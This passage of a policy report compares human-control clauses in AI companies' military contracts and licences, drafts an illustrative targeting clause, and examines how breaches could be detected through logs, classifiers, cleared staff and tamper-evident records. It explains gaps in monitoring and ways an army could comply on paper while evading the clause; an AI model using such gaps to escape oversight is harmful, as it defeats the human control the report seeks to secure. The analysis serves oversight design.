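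The best defence of the wording is that the sentence begins with "the parties agree". The parties presumably meant it to have some effect, and a court might look for one. But the Department's lawyers would point out that the parties could have written "shall not" if they had wanted a firm promise.

The final words turn the ban into a condition, because they allow autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight and control. The reported wording does not define "appropriate". It resembles the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Department could argue that any weapon that passes the directive's review also satisfies Google's contract. Google's spokesperson publicly shortened the phrase to "appropriate human oversight", leaving out control.

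A minimum review time in seconds would be easier to apply. Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, so that operators have at least a few seconds to think. Five seconds would prevent the most automatic approvals, but it is only a quarter of the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer said he spent on each person marked by Lavender.

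Google's wording is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because it sets its own standard. If no law required human control and the Department abolished all its policies on it, OpenAI's ban would no longer apply to anything, but Google's contract would still call, though weakly, for human oversight and control.

It also mentions target selection, which comes before directing a weapon. This could mean target selection for any weapon, or only target selection by an autonomous one. If a model approved vehicles for attack by ordinary artillery, the sentence would apply only under the first reading. During the negotiations, The Information reported that Google had proposed language covering autonomous weapons, "including targeting". If that summary was exact, Google asked for more than it got, because targeting also covers finding, nominating and ranking targets.

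The contract adds that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The Department's interest in this term is understandable, since no army wants a supplier deciding mid-battle whether a strike may go ahead. The term does not have to cancel the sentence on oversight, because Google could still complain of a breach after a decision has been made. But if Google tried to cut off the service during an operation, the Department could call that a veto. The word "lawful" would not help Google much, because a strike can be lawful and still lack appropriate oversight.

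Google also has to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. A government has good reasons to want such adjustments. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. Filters made for the public would presumably interfere with military work even more.

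The press reports mention no exception to this duty for filters that support the human-control clause, so the government could ask Google to relax a filter that stops Gemini from selecting targets. Google would have to help, or argue that a sentence containing "should not" entitles it to refuse.

The Department is the other party, so attribution is straightforward here too. Use is much harder to observe than under OpenAI's deal because, as The Next Web points out, Google cannot see queries or outputs on isolated classified networks. More than 600 employees raised the same problem in a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the deal. The reports describe no remedy for breaching the sentence on oversight.

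### Anthropic's undefined ban

Anthropic's clause led to the biggest dispute, but the company has described it in several ways. Its complaint refers to a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight" in some places and on "lethal autonomous warfare" in others. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes a government-specific addendum to the usage policy that "broadly prohibited" Claude's use "in connection with" lethal autonomous warfare. The nearest thing to a definition is in a public statement by the company's chief executive. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets.

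These versions give different results for the radar-hunting drone. Under Amodei's explanation, it is unclear whether the drone would be banned. The drone selects and engages its target, but an officer chose the area, the time and the list of signals, so the Department could deny that humans were out of the loop "entirely". A ban on autonomous warfare "without human oversight" might allow the drone once it had a video link and an abort button. The phrase "in connection with" is so broad that it might stop Claude from scheduling the drone's repairs. None of the versions clearly forbids approving forty vehicles in two minutes, because a human was in the loop.

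The public usage policy doesn't help interpret the phrase. According to the complaint, the policy has always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, but the current text never uses those words. It bans weapons work in general, which has the same result, and separately lists "battlefield management" among the forbidden ways of tracking people without their consent. Anthropic's early exceptions for government, described in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, allowed selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence but kept the general ban on designing or using weapons.

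Missile defence shows the problem with leaving this line undefined. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025, Under Secretary Emil Michael asked Amodei whether the ban would stop Anthropic from helping if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States. By 25 February, NBC News was reporting that Anthropic would allow its models to be used for missile defence. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" doesn't make clear whether the ban covers missile defence, since an interceptor that destroys an unmanned missile may kill nobody but is still part of a war.

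An explicit exception for defensive weapons would have helped, but Michael rejected the distinction it depends on. *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes emails in which he wrote that his world makes no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. His own Department's directive does distinguish between them when it exempts some weapons from senior review.

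Michael also declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Either way, a clause that requires a phone call during a missile attack would be useless to the military, so the exceptions have to be written into the text.

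In public, the two sides sometimes seemed to agree, but the Pentagon's statement was compatible with weapons that the directive calls autonomous. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). An officer who only sets the search area for a drone is still involved. Anthropic complained that the contract language it then received made "virtually no progress" on preventing the uses it objected to.

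Anthropic's ban has an advantage over the other two because it does not depend on Department policy or on the word "appropriate", and it clearly covers a system in which Claude carries out a whole attack by itself. It is weaker in less extreme cases, and violations on the Department's own systems would be hard to observe and attribute.

Elon Musk's xAI has also signed a deal for classified work. The Next Web lists it with Google and OpenAI as a supplier on any-lawful-use terms, but does not quote any human-control wording from xAI's contract.

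### Open-weights licences

Licences for downloadable models rarely distinguish between autonomous and human-controlled weapons. The acceptable use policy that Meta published with its Llama 4 models in 2025 forbids uses related to the military and warfare, even if a human approves every shot. Yet Meta had announced in November 2024 that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Like Anthropic, Meta has a strict public policy but makes exceptions for governments it chooses.

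The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) combine open access with a list of forbidden uses. One widely used version, OpenRAIL-M, requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to include the same restrictions as an enforceable term. But its standard list does not mention weapons. The closest item forbids fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. A lawyer could argue that this covers an automated decision to kill someone, although the wording fits decisions about loans and benefits much better.

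Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models also listed prohibited uses, which anyone redistributing the models had to pass on. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence in April 2026, as The Next Web notes. Apache 2.0 requires users to keep certain notices but does not restrict what they do with the model. That same month, Google put a sentence about human oversight into its Gemini contract with the Pentagon, but the Gemma 4 licence, which is open to any army, has no such sentence.

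Many Chinese models have similarly permissive terms. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, both of which allow any use. DeepSeek's older model licence had prohibited all military use. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence whose only added condition is that very large commercial products must display the model's name, so it does not restrict use in weapons.

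A licensor that chooses Apache 2.0 or MIT gives up any contractual objection to an autonomous weapon built with its model. There are still reasonable arguments for these licences. Their standard terms save a hospital or a small company from having to interpret a long list of forbidden uses, and a restriction would probably stop few armies, because the licensor does not know who has downloaded the model.

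### The terms side by side

The last column of the table names whoever makes the first judgment about compliance in practice, before any dispute reaches a court.

| Terms | Who is bound | What they forbid | What "control" means | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | The Department | Independently directing autonomous weapons, or taking over decisions that need human approval, where a rule requires a human | Whatever law, regulation or Department policy requires | The Department interprets its own policy; OpenAI can check traffic and terminate |
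| Google, April 2026 | The Department, if "should not" binds it at all | Autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate oversight and control | "Appropriate", with no known definition | The Department, since Google has no veto and cannot see the use |
| Anthropic, terms for Department work | Platform partners, and the Department only if their contracts pass the terms on | Lethal autonomous warfare | No known contractual definition; Amodei describes weapons with no human in the loop | The Department and its contractors, since Anthropic cannot see the use |
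| Anthropic, public usage policy | Ordinary customers | Weapons work in general | Makes no difference to the ban | Anthropic |
| Meta, Llama 4 policy | Anyone who accepts the licence | Military and warfare uses, apart from Meta's exceptions | Makes no difference to the ban | Meta, if it learns of the use |
| OpenRAIL-M | Anyone who accepts the licence, and those to whom they pass the model | A list of uses that does not mention weapons | Not mentioned | The licensor, if it learns of the use |
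| Apache 2.0 and MIT | Anyone who redistributes the model, but only to keep notices | No particular use | Not mentioned | Nobody |

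## How could a clause be written precisely enough to enforce?

Google's contract allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight and control, but no outsider can tell when control stops being appropriate. A firmer clause could set a rule, such as "an officer approves each target before anyone fires". The contract can also require procedures such as testing the software and recording every approval. A workable clause probably has to combine these methods, because each has a weakness that another can offset.

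### Standards, rules and process duties

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content the drafters decide beforehand, from standards such as "appropriate", whose content a judge or the parties decide after the event. In 1992 the American law professor Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write, while standards take more work each time someone has to apply them. A rule is therefore worth writing for conduct that happens often and in much the same form, such as approving targets. A strike cell that receives 240 nominations in each of three daily shifts makes 21,600 decisions in a 30-day month, and its officers cannot ask a lawyer what "appropriate" means before each one.

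Standards are better for situations that vary too much to list. Sari and Evans give the example of a wounded enemy soldier, whom the law protects only if he has stopped fighting. No list of injuries could settle who is still a threat, so the legal test is what a reasonable fighter would have thought in the circumstances. Because such standards are open-ended, states and commentators still disagree about what many of these provisions require.

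Process duties are common in safety certification. Civil aviation authorities require the makers of flight software to link each requirement to code and tests, with more evidence where a failure would be worse. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the version of Directive 3000.09 that applied until January 2023, similarly required new tests whenever a weapon was changed after its first operational tests, to confirm that its critical safety features still worked. An outsider with access can check such a duty fairly easily by confirming that the test report exists. But an army could test and report conscientiously while its software attacked targets that nobody had approved.

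Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* recommends a similar mixture for a treaty: a general obligation to keep meaningful human control, flat prohibitions on some weapons, and positive duties for the rest. The general obligation closes loopholes, and clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce. Its model is a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which first requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and then sets out particular bans and precautions. People drafting a contract should rely mainly on the flat prohibition and use the general duty only to help interpret the rest.

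Detail can also help the buyer. Sari and Evans want Britain's Ministry of Defence to give industry detailed legal requirements early, because companies may otherwise build systems that the armed forces cannot lawfully use. They found almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the ministry's guidance on military AI, but only three on the law.

### Definitions

The following clause is an illustration written for this report. No company or government has proposed it, and its numbers are placeholders that the parties would have to negotiate.

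> 1. In this clause:
>
> - "Weapon" means a munition, gun or armed craft, together with the software it needs to aim, guide itself or fire.
> - "Target" means a particular person, object or place that somebody considers attacking or that a Weapon attacks.
> - "Nominate" means to put forward a Target, under any heading, for a decision on whether to attack it.
> - "Select" means to decide to attack a particular Target.
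> - "Engage" means to fire or release a Weapon at a Target, or to commit a Weapon already in flight to it.
> - "Approving Person" means a human being whom the Licensee has authorised to approve attacks of that kind and who is named in the Approval Record.
> - "Bounded Group" means no more than 12 Targets that stand or move together, each of which the Approving Person has examined.

The clause applies the directive's factual test, whether a human had to do anything before the strike, to the attack rather than the machine, and does not use the term "autonomous weapon". It therefore also covers ordinary missiles fired at a list of vehicles that a model proposed, and avoids arguments about equipment that an army can use in more than one way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an American drone that can carry out a whole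 mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with its maker's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether it attacks. The clause would allow the drone's use only if an operator makes that decision.

"Weapon" includes only the software that a weapon needs to work, so it excludes a warship's maintenance records. The words "under whatever heading" prevent a supplier from avoiding the clause by renaming its list of proposed targets.

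"Approving Person" needs its own definition because the directive's "operator" is not necessarily the person who approves a target. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive's 2023 version removed "human" before "operator", but defined an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. In a strike cell, the approving commander may operate neither. The clause specifies a human being because "person" ordinarily includes companies in American federal law.

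The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to attack a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Just Security points out that the Pentagon does not clearly explain how tightly bounded such a group must be. The clause therefore limits the number of targets, requires them to be together and requires each one to be examined, so that an army cannot call just any list of targets a group.

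### The prohibition

> 2. The Licensee shall not engage a Target with the Model's help unless an Approving Person has first approved that Target, or a Bounded Group that contains it. The Model has helped if its output nominated or ranked the Target, matched a Weapon to it, or steered or fired the Weapon. Each Target or Bounded Group requires a separate act of approval. Silence, the end of a countdown and a place in a ranking are not approval.
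>
> 3. The Licensee shall not use the Model to write, train or test software that selects or engages Targets, unless an exception in paragraph 6 applies or the finished system can engage a Target only with the approval that paragraph 2 requires.

Paragraph 2 depends on the order of the approval and the shot. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent. It bans mines that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, even if the explosive is identical. Human Rights Watch therefore cites the treaty as evidence that a ban can depend on human control.

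The list of ways the model can "help" leaves out background analysis and object labelling, so the clause doesn't apply to most intelligence work. If an analyst proposes a target after reading a model's summary, it is the analyst who has nominated it. But labels that software copies straight to the target list still count as nominations.

Paragraph 3 restricts development according to what the finished system can do. A capability test is too broad for most of a licence, but development is different because the engineers finish before anybody uses the weapon, so there is no conduct in the field to judge. The restriction covers only the functions that select and engage targets. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats dual-use technology similarly, restricting toxic chemicals intended as weapons but not peaceful chemistry.

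### Duties before approval

> 4. When the Model has nominated a Target:
>
> - Before approving the Target, the Approving Person shall examine at least one source that does not come from the Model or from the record behind the nomination, and check that source's age.
> - The Licensee shall not send its Approving Persons more nominations in a shift than they can review at six minutes each.
> - The Approving Person may refuse. A refusal stops the attack, and nobody may nominate the Target again without new information. The Licensee shall not punish a refusal made in good faith.

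These duties make some of the conditions for a real approval checkable. At Minab, examining a recent satellite image would have counted as examining another source, but a second look at the outdated intelligence record would not have.

The six minutes limit how much work the commander plans for a shift, not how long each review has to last. If *P* officers each have *M* minutes for reviews, the commander may plan for at most *P* × *M* ÷ 6 nominations. A commander who expects more can add officers or postpone some nominations. Each vehicle in a Bounded Group counts separately.

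The ban on renominating a refused target means that a vehicle an officer wrongly refused is safe until somebody learns something new about it. But without the ban, a commander could send each refused target to other officers until one said yes.

### The approval record

> 5. The Licensee's software shall create an Approval Record at the time of each decision, and the Licensee shall keep it for ten years.

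| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Target, position and time of last sighting | Comparing the object that the officer approved with the object that the weapon hit |
| Who or what nominated the target, and the model version | Stopping the army from presenting a model's proposals as an analyst's |
| Sources that the officer opened, with their dates | Exposing reliance on a single old record |
| Times of nomination, opening, decision and engagement | Showing that approval came first, and how long the review could have lasted |
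| Approving Person's name or service number | Linking the decision to one human being |
| Decision, and any new information after an earlier refusal | Showing whether refusals stopped attacks |
| Number and positions of the targets in a Bounded Group | Preventing later additions to the group |
| Expiry time | Showing when the permission ended |
| Any exception used, with its limits | Checking an attack that had no individual approval |

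The ten-year minimum comes from the Arms Trade Treaty, an agreement on international sales of conventional weapons, which requires states to keep export records for that long. The United States never ratified it, so the treaty is useful only as a drafting model. The record can stay on the army's network, and a service number can replace the name in any copy that leaves the network.

### Missile defence, urgent targets and lost contact

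> 6. Paragraph 2 does not require approval of each Target in these cases:
>
> - A Weapon defends people, territory, a base, a vehicle or a vessel against munitions or uncrewed craft that are on their way to attack. A human has switched the defence on, has set its area and hours, and can switch it off.
> - An Approving Person has authorised in advance a stated number of attacks on one type of military equipment, within four square kilometres and for no more than one hour. A human has first checked the area for civilian objects that the system could mistake for that equipment.
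>
> Neither exception permits a Weapon whose target profile represents people.
>
> 7. Every approval has an expiry time and covers only the Targets that the Approving Person examined. A Weapon that loses contact may finish its attack on such a Target before that time, but may not switch to another.

The exception for incoming weapons resembles the directive's exemption for the supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles. The clause also covers territory, because an American government is likely to raise the case of a missile aimed at a city before any other.

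The exception for advance approval is harder to justify, since software chooses the individual target. It is meant for urgent targets such as a loaded rocket launcher. It limits the same four things as the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS: target type, area, duration and number of attacks. It also requires the target to be military equipment and bans target profiles that represent people, following the two limits that the ICRC proposed. A licensor that finds this exception too generous could delete it, but the army would then have to let some launchers escape or find another supplier.

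Paragraph 7 follows a rule in the 2012 directive. The directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

### Dated policies

> 8. The Licensee shall test every system that relies on the Model for target nomination, selection or engagement, and shall test it again after each change of model. The tests shall meet the requirements of Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023, which is reproduced in an annex. Later versions of the directive do not loosen this duty.

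The directive's date matters more than it used to. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a first update of the directive and a review every year. The meaning of a contract that cites "Department policy" could therefore change each year.

Under paragraph 8, the government can still change the law, but it must keep the old testing for systems that use one supplier's model. Reproducing the text in an annex also helps with users the directive does not apply to. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

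### End-use undertakings as a model for flow-down

> 9. Before the Licensee gives anyone else the Model, its nominations, or targeting software made with the Model, the recipient shall sign this clause as a promise to the Licensor.

An ordinary flow-down can leave the licensor with no claim against the final user. Export control binds that user more directly, through an end-use undertaking. When an American company exports significant military equipment, the State Department requires a certificate signed by both the foreign buyer and the foreign end user. They promise not to pass the equipment on without American permission, and the department can require the foreign government to sign too. The British version also includes a promise not to use the goods for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

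In an AI licence, this would require the military user to sign a promise to the licensor, even if a reseller, a cloud provider and an integrator stood between them. The contract with the integrator would make that signature a condition of delivery. Paragraph 9 also covers nominations because otherwise an army could give a model's target list to an ally that had made no such promise.

The comparison has a serious limit. A government that demands an end-use undertaking can refuse future export licences and prosecute people who lie to it, but a company that demands one from a government can usually rely only on its contract. Export undertakings also deal mainly with where equipment goes, which is easier to verify than how an officer reached a decision.

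### When records are missing

> 10. If the Licensee cannot produce the Approval Record for an engagement within 30 days of a request under this contract, the parties shall presume that nobody approved the Target. They shall presume the same if an Approving Person approved ten or more Targets in a row, spending less than one minute on each. The Licensee may rebut either presumption with other evidence.
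>
> 11. This clause is meant to ensure that a human with the time, information and authority to refuse decides on each attack. If the wording is in doubt, the parties shall read it to serve that purpose.

Without a presumption, an army that kept no records would be in a better position than one that kept honest records of its mistakes. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in a 1946 case about a pottery company. It allowed workers whose employer had not kept proper records of their hours to rely on reasonable inferences, which the employer then had to rebut with evidence. The reasoning fits a military licence well, because the licensee controls the records and the licensor cannot reconstruct them.

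The presumption must be open to rebuttal because wars destroy records, and busy people neglect them. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for more than $1 billion worth of sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine. An overdue inventory does not show that anyone stole or misused a weapon. Similarly, an army might lack records because a missile destroyed a server, and it could then rebut the presumption with radio recordings or testimony from the officer who approved the target. The presumption would establish a breach of contract, not a war crime.

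The presumption about speed deals with an officer who clicks "approve" forty times without looking. It sets no minimum review time, because an officer who studied the vehicles all morning may approve them quickly in the afternoon, and the record would show the earlier work. A UN draft of July 2024 also treated weapons as autonomous if they require only nominal human input after activation. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported this as protection against bad-faith interpretations.

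### Six test cases

Working through scenarios is a good way to find gaps in a legal text. The UN's disarmament research institute ran four scenario workshops for diplomats during the August and September talks, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office.

An analyst might use the model to summarise a year of intelligence reports and learn that an enemy unit hides its launchers in orchards. The clause allows this and requires no record, because the summary does not put forward a particular target. If the analyst asks which orchard to bomb, the answer is a nomination. A summary that identifies one orchard as the greatest threat in the valley, without mentioning an attack, is harder to classify, because the analyst could treat it as information and the licensor could treat it as a nomination. The safest course is to create a record whenever an attack on that orchard follows.

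Next, the model nominates forty vehicles and an officer approves the whole list with one click after two minutes. This is a breach because each target requires a separate act of approval, and forty vehicles are too many for one Bounded Group. If the officer instead clicks forty times, at three seconds per vehicle, the presumption about speed applies, and the army has to show that somebody with authority examined the vehicles earlier. A patient officer could still evade the clause by opening each drone video, waiting just over a minute and approving the vehicle without watching, and the record would show nothing wrong.

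If a commander sends a swarm to destroy any tank within an area of 30 by 30 kilometres over six hours, and the model assigns the drones to the tanks they find, that also breaches the clause. The commander approved a class of targets, and the area and time far exceed the limits for advance approval. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a swarm sets out to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered. The clause allows each drone to attack a tank that the officer examined before launch, if the formation had no more than 12 tanks, but not a similar tank that arrived later. The two may look identical from above, so unless a sensor followed each tank continuously, nobody may be able to prove which one the drone hit.

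If missiles are flying towards a city, the clause allows a defence system that uses the model to launch interceptors without human approval for each one, provided a human has switched the system on, set its area and hours, and can switch it off. Nobody has to contact the licensor during the attack. The exception does not cover firing at a crewed enemy aircraft, a launcher on the ground, or a friendly aircraft that the system mistakes for a missile, as the Patriot system did in 2003. Such a mistake would therefore breach the clause even if the system's operators followed every procedure. An army could reasonably object, so the parties might agree that an honest mistake only creates a duty to report it and test the system again.

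Engineers use the model to write software for an attack drone's seeker, which recognises a target and guides the drone into it. The drone contains no language model. Paragraph 3 allows this work if the drone cannot attack without an officer's prior approval of that target. If a change of settings would let the drone choose any vehicle of a certain type, writing the software is already a breach, unless an exception applies. The main difficulty is proof, because a contractor may combine a little model-written code with a lot of older code. The Pentagon has had procedures for AI-assisted software since 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The parties could require labels on targeting code that a model wrote, but a label would not show what engineers later did with that code.

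In the last case, an officer approves one rocket launcher, and jamming then cuts the data link to the drone. The drone may continue if it still recognises that launcher and the approval has not expired. This is close to existing practice. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists "fire and forget" missiles among the weapons the directive treats as semi-autonomous. But if the launcher drives up to a farmhouse after the link fails, the officer would want to stop the attack and could not. A short expiry time reduces this risk without removing it, and the clause does not settle whether the strike is lawful. If the drone loses the launcher and dives at another, the army has broken the contract, however similar the two vehicles are.

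### Objections

The more exact a clause is, the more easily an army can see how to comply without changing much, as the patient officer in the second test case does. The presumption about speed makes such compliance slower and more tedious, and the licensor can argue from paragraph 11 if the pattern becomes obvious. Regular exercises with planted mistakes would help more, because an officer who isn't looking will miss them. A licensor with enough bargaining power should require the army to run these exercises and report the results. But a contract cannot make an officer think, and a commander who wants approvals to be a formality will probably manage to make them one.

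Precise terms can also go out of date. To delay this, the clause describes events, such as nominating a target or firing at it, rather than particular kinds of model. The numbers could go into a schedule that the parties review every year, with the old figures in force until both agree on new ones. That rule protects the licensor from gradual weakening of the terms, but it may also preserve a number that was wrong from the start. The clause has a larger gap for systems that plan a whole operation. Just Security mentions "agentic warfare", in which AI agents propose courses of action to commanders and carry out several steps themselves. A model used to decide which valley to attack first may affect more lives than one that ranks vehicles, even if it never nominates a target.

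The military's best objection to precise limits is that they can reveal tactics. An enemy who knows that approvals expire after ten minutes can jam a drone's data link and hide until the approval lapses. One who knows that advance approval covers only four square kilometres can spread its launchers over a larger area. The parties can deal with most of this problem by publishing the clause and keeping the numbers in a classified schedule. The licensor would then need people with security clearances, which a small company may not have. The public would know that the army had promised limits on area and time, but could not judge whether those limits were strict.

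## How could a breach be detected?

Under the illustrative clause, if the army cannot produce the approval record for a target within 30 days of a request, the parties presume that nobody approved the target. The licensor has no reason to request a record unless it suspects that its model helped with an attack. How it could suspect this depends on whether the model runs on the licensor's servers, the army's own network, or a computer the licensor does not know about.

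### Logs, classifiers and cleared staff

A licensor that hosts its model can log every request, including the account, time, model version, input and output. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty ways to monitor and control AI models in use, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS can all trace requests to a customer's account. But the records may not last long. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google for 90, and some customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep none.

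These are commercial terms, and a classified contract may set longer periods. But seven months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and a 30-day log would have been deleted long before then. A contract should therefore require the host to keep its logs for as long as the army keeps its approval records.

Nobody can read millions of log entries, so hosts use classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to belong to a forbidden category. If the score is high, the host can block the answer or send it to a person for review. OpenAI runs classifiers on the Department of War's traffic and believes its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

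OpenAI also has staff with security clearances on the project. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract amendment, obtained through a lawsuit, that allows the company's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. An engineer there might notice something missing from the logs, such as a screen that approves every target after ten minutes. But the engineer's job is to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules may prevent the engineer from reporting the problem to colleagues without clearance.

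The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's staff have any right to inspect how officers use the model's answers. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks.

Refusals are also useful evidence. If a model suddenly starts refusing many requests from one unit, the host has a reason to ask what that unit is trying to do. A model that refuses less often produces fewer such warnings. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates" in one of the released documents. OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that the document was a draft and that the final contract contains no such clause. A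 government lawyer had first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. If outsiders cannot establish the contract's terms, they are unlikely to discover a breach of them.

### Ten thousand alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose the Department sends 10 million requests, of which 100 are forbidden, and the classifier catches 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 forbidden requests and about 10,000 permitted ones.

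| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Allowed requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is true. At six minutes each, reviewing all the alarms would take about 1,010 hours, or 25 working weeks. The reviewer would also need a security clearance. These rates are illustrative, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% may be optimistic for an army, since many of its ordinary requests mention weapons and targets. At 1%, there would be 100,000 false alarms.

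A second check reduces the number of alarms. Suppose a slower and more capable model rereads every alarm, keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. That leaves 89 true alarms and 500 false ones, so about one in seven is now true, but the second check has also dismissed ten real breaches.

The host can also group alarms by the software that caused them. If all 100 forbidden requests come from one targeting program that sends 10,000 requests in total, that program sets off about 109 alarms instead of the ten normal for a program of its size, so it would stand out clearly. Grouping works less well when forbidden requests come from many places. It can also cast suspicion on the wrong office. For example, a school that teaches officers the law of targeting would probably set off many false alarms.

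### What a request leaves out

The main problem with hosted monitoring is that a request seldom shows whether a human later approved the attack, and a better classifier would not solve this. A careful strike cell and a careless one would send the same request to rank forty vehicles, because the officer decides afterwards, probably in another program.

Some breaches do appear in the log. An engineer may ask the model to write code that fires at any target nobody rejects within ten minutes. If the army connects the model directly to a program that sends firing commands, the host can see the model issue a command without prior approval. Hosting therefore makes it much easier to detect forbidden development work, or a model that carries out the attack itself, than an inattentive officer.

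The parties could narrow this gap by having the army's software report to the host. After each decision on a target that the model nominated, the software would send the nomination's number, the time and the word "approved" or "refused", without any details of the target. The host could then notice, for example, that a unit had approved forty targets in two minutes. It would still have to trust that the reports were accurate.

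A log also identifies an account, but not necessarily the people behind a request. OpenAI's additional terms of March 2026 exclude military intelligence agencies such as the NSA. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asks how this exclusion would work in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or when another part of the Department runs a task for an intelligence agency. The published terms do not settle either case.

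### How Microsoft investigated a military customer

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this. Earlier that year, the company had looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology and found no evidence of a breach. After the new report, Microsoft (2025) brought in the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

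*Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message from Microsoft's president to its employees, explains that the investigators used the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open any of the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The company's records supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled some of the services by late September.

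The case shows that a host can confirm a breach without reading a customer's secrets, at least when the breach requires a lot of storage. But journalists had to raise the suspicion first, and Smith acknowledged that their sources had information Microsoft could not access. Business records would be less useful for detecting breaches of a human-control clause, because an army's bill for 240 nominations is the same whether its officers study the targets or approve them all without looking.

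### What Anthropic could see

Once a model runs on the customer's network, the licensor can no longer see even the logs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts to Claude or the risk scores recorded on the Department's network, and could not alter or shut down a deployed model.

Much of this comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The company had an interest in showing that it had no secret access, because the government had called it a sabotage risk. But the government had just as strong an interest in showing the opposite and offered no evidence against him, so the finding seems solid. Because of this lack of access, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know the answer when Bloomberg asked him whether the company's tools had played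 a part in the Minab strike, as The Intercept recounts.

The risk scores are a missed opportunity, because the Department already has them and could give Anthropic a monthly count of high scores without revealing any prompts. A jump from 20 to 2,000 would give Anthropic a reason to ask questions, though it would not prove a breach.

Testing is another possible source of information. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the Department and outside cloud providers try it on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests and only responds to feedback. A licensor with the right to read a summary of the tests would at least learn what kinds of work the military had in mind.

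The Department would probably not let Anthropic add monitoring software. At a hearing in May, a government lawyer said the military feared that the model might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A military with that fear will want to inspect anything that reports to the supplier. Without direct monitoring, detecting a breach has to depend on evidence that the military creates and holds but an outsider can check.

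### Tamper-evident approval records

An auditor would naturally start with the approval record, but an army that keeps its own records could rewrite them after a bad strike. A standard method from computer security makes such changes detectable. The software turns each record into a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters even one character. Each hash depends on the one before it, so a change to an old record alters every later hash. Once a day the army sends the latest hash to the licensor or an auditor, who can't learn anything about the targets from it. If an auditor later recomputes the hashes from the army's records and gets a different result, somebody has changed, removed or inserted a record.

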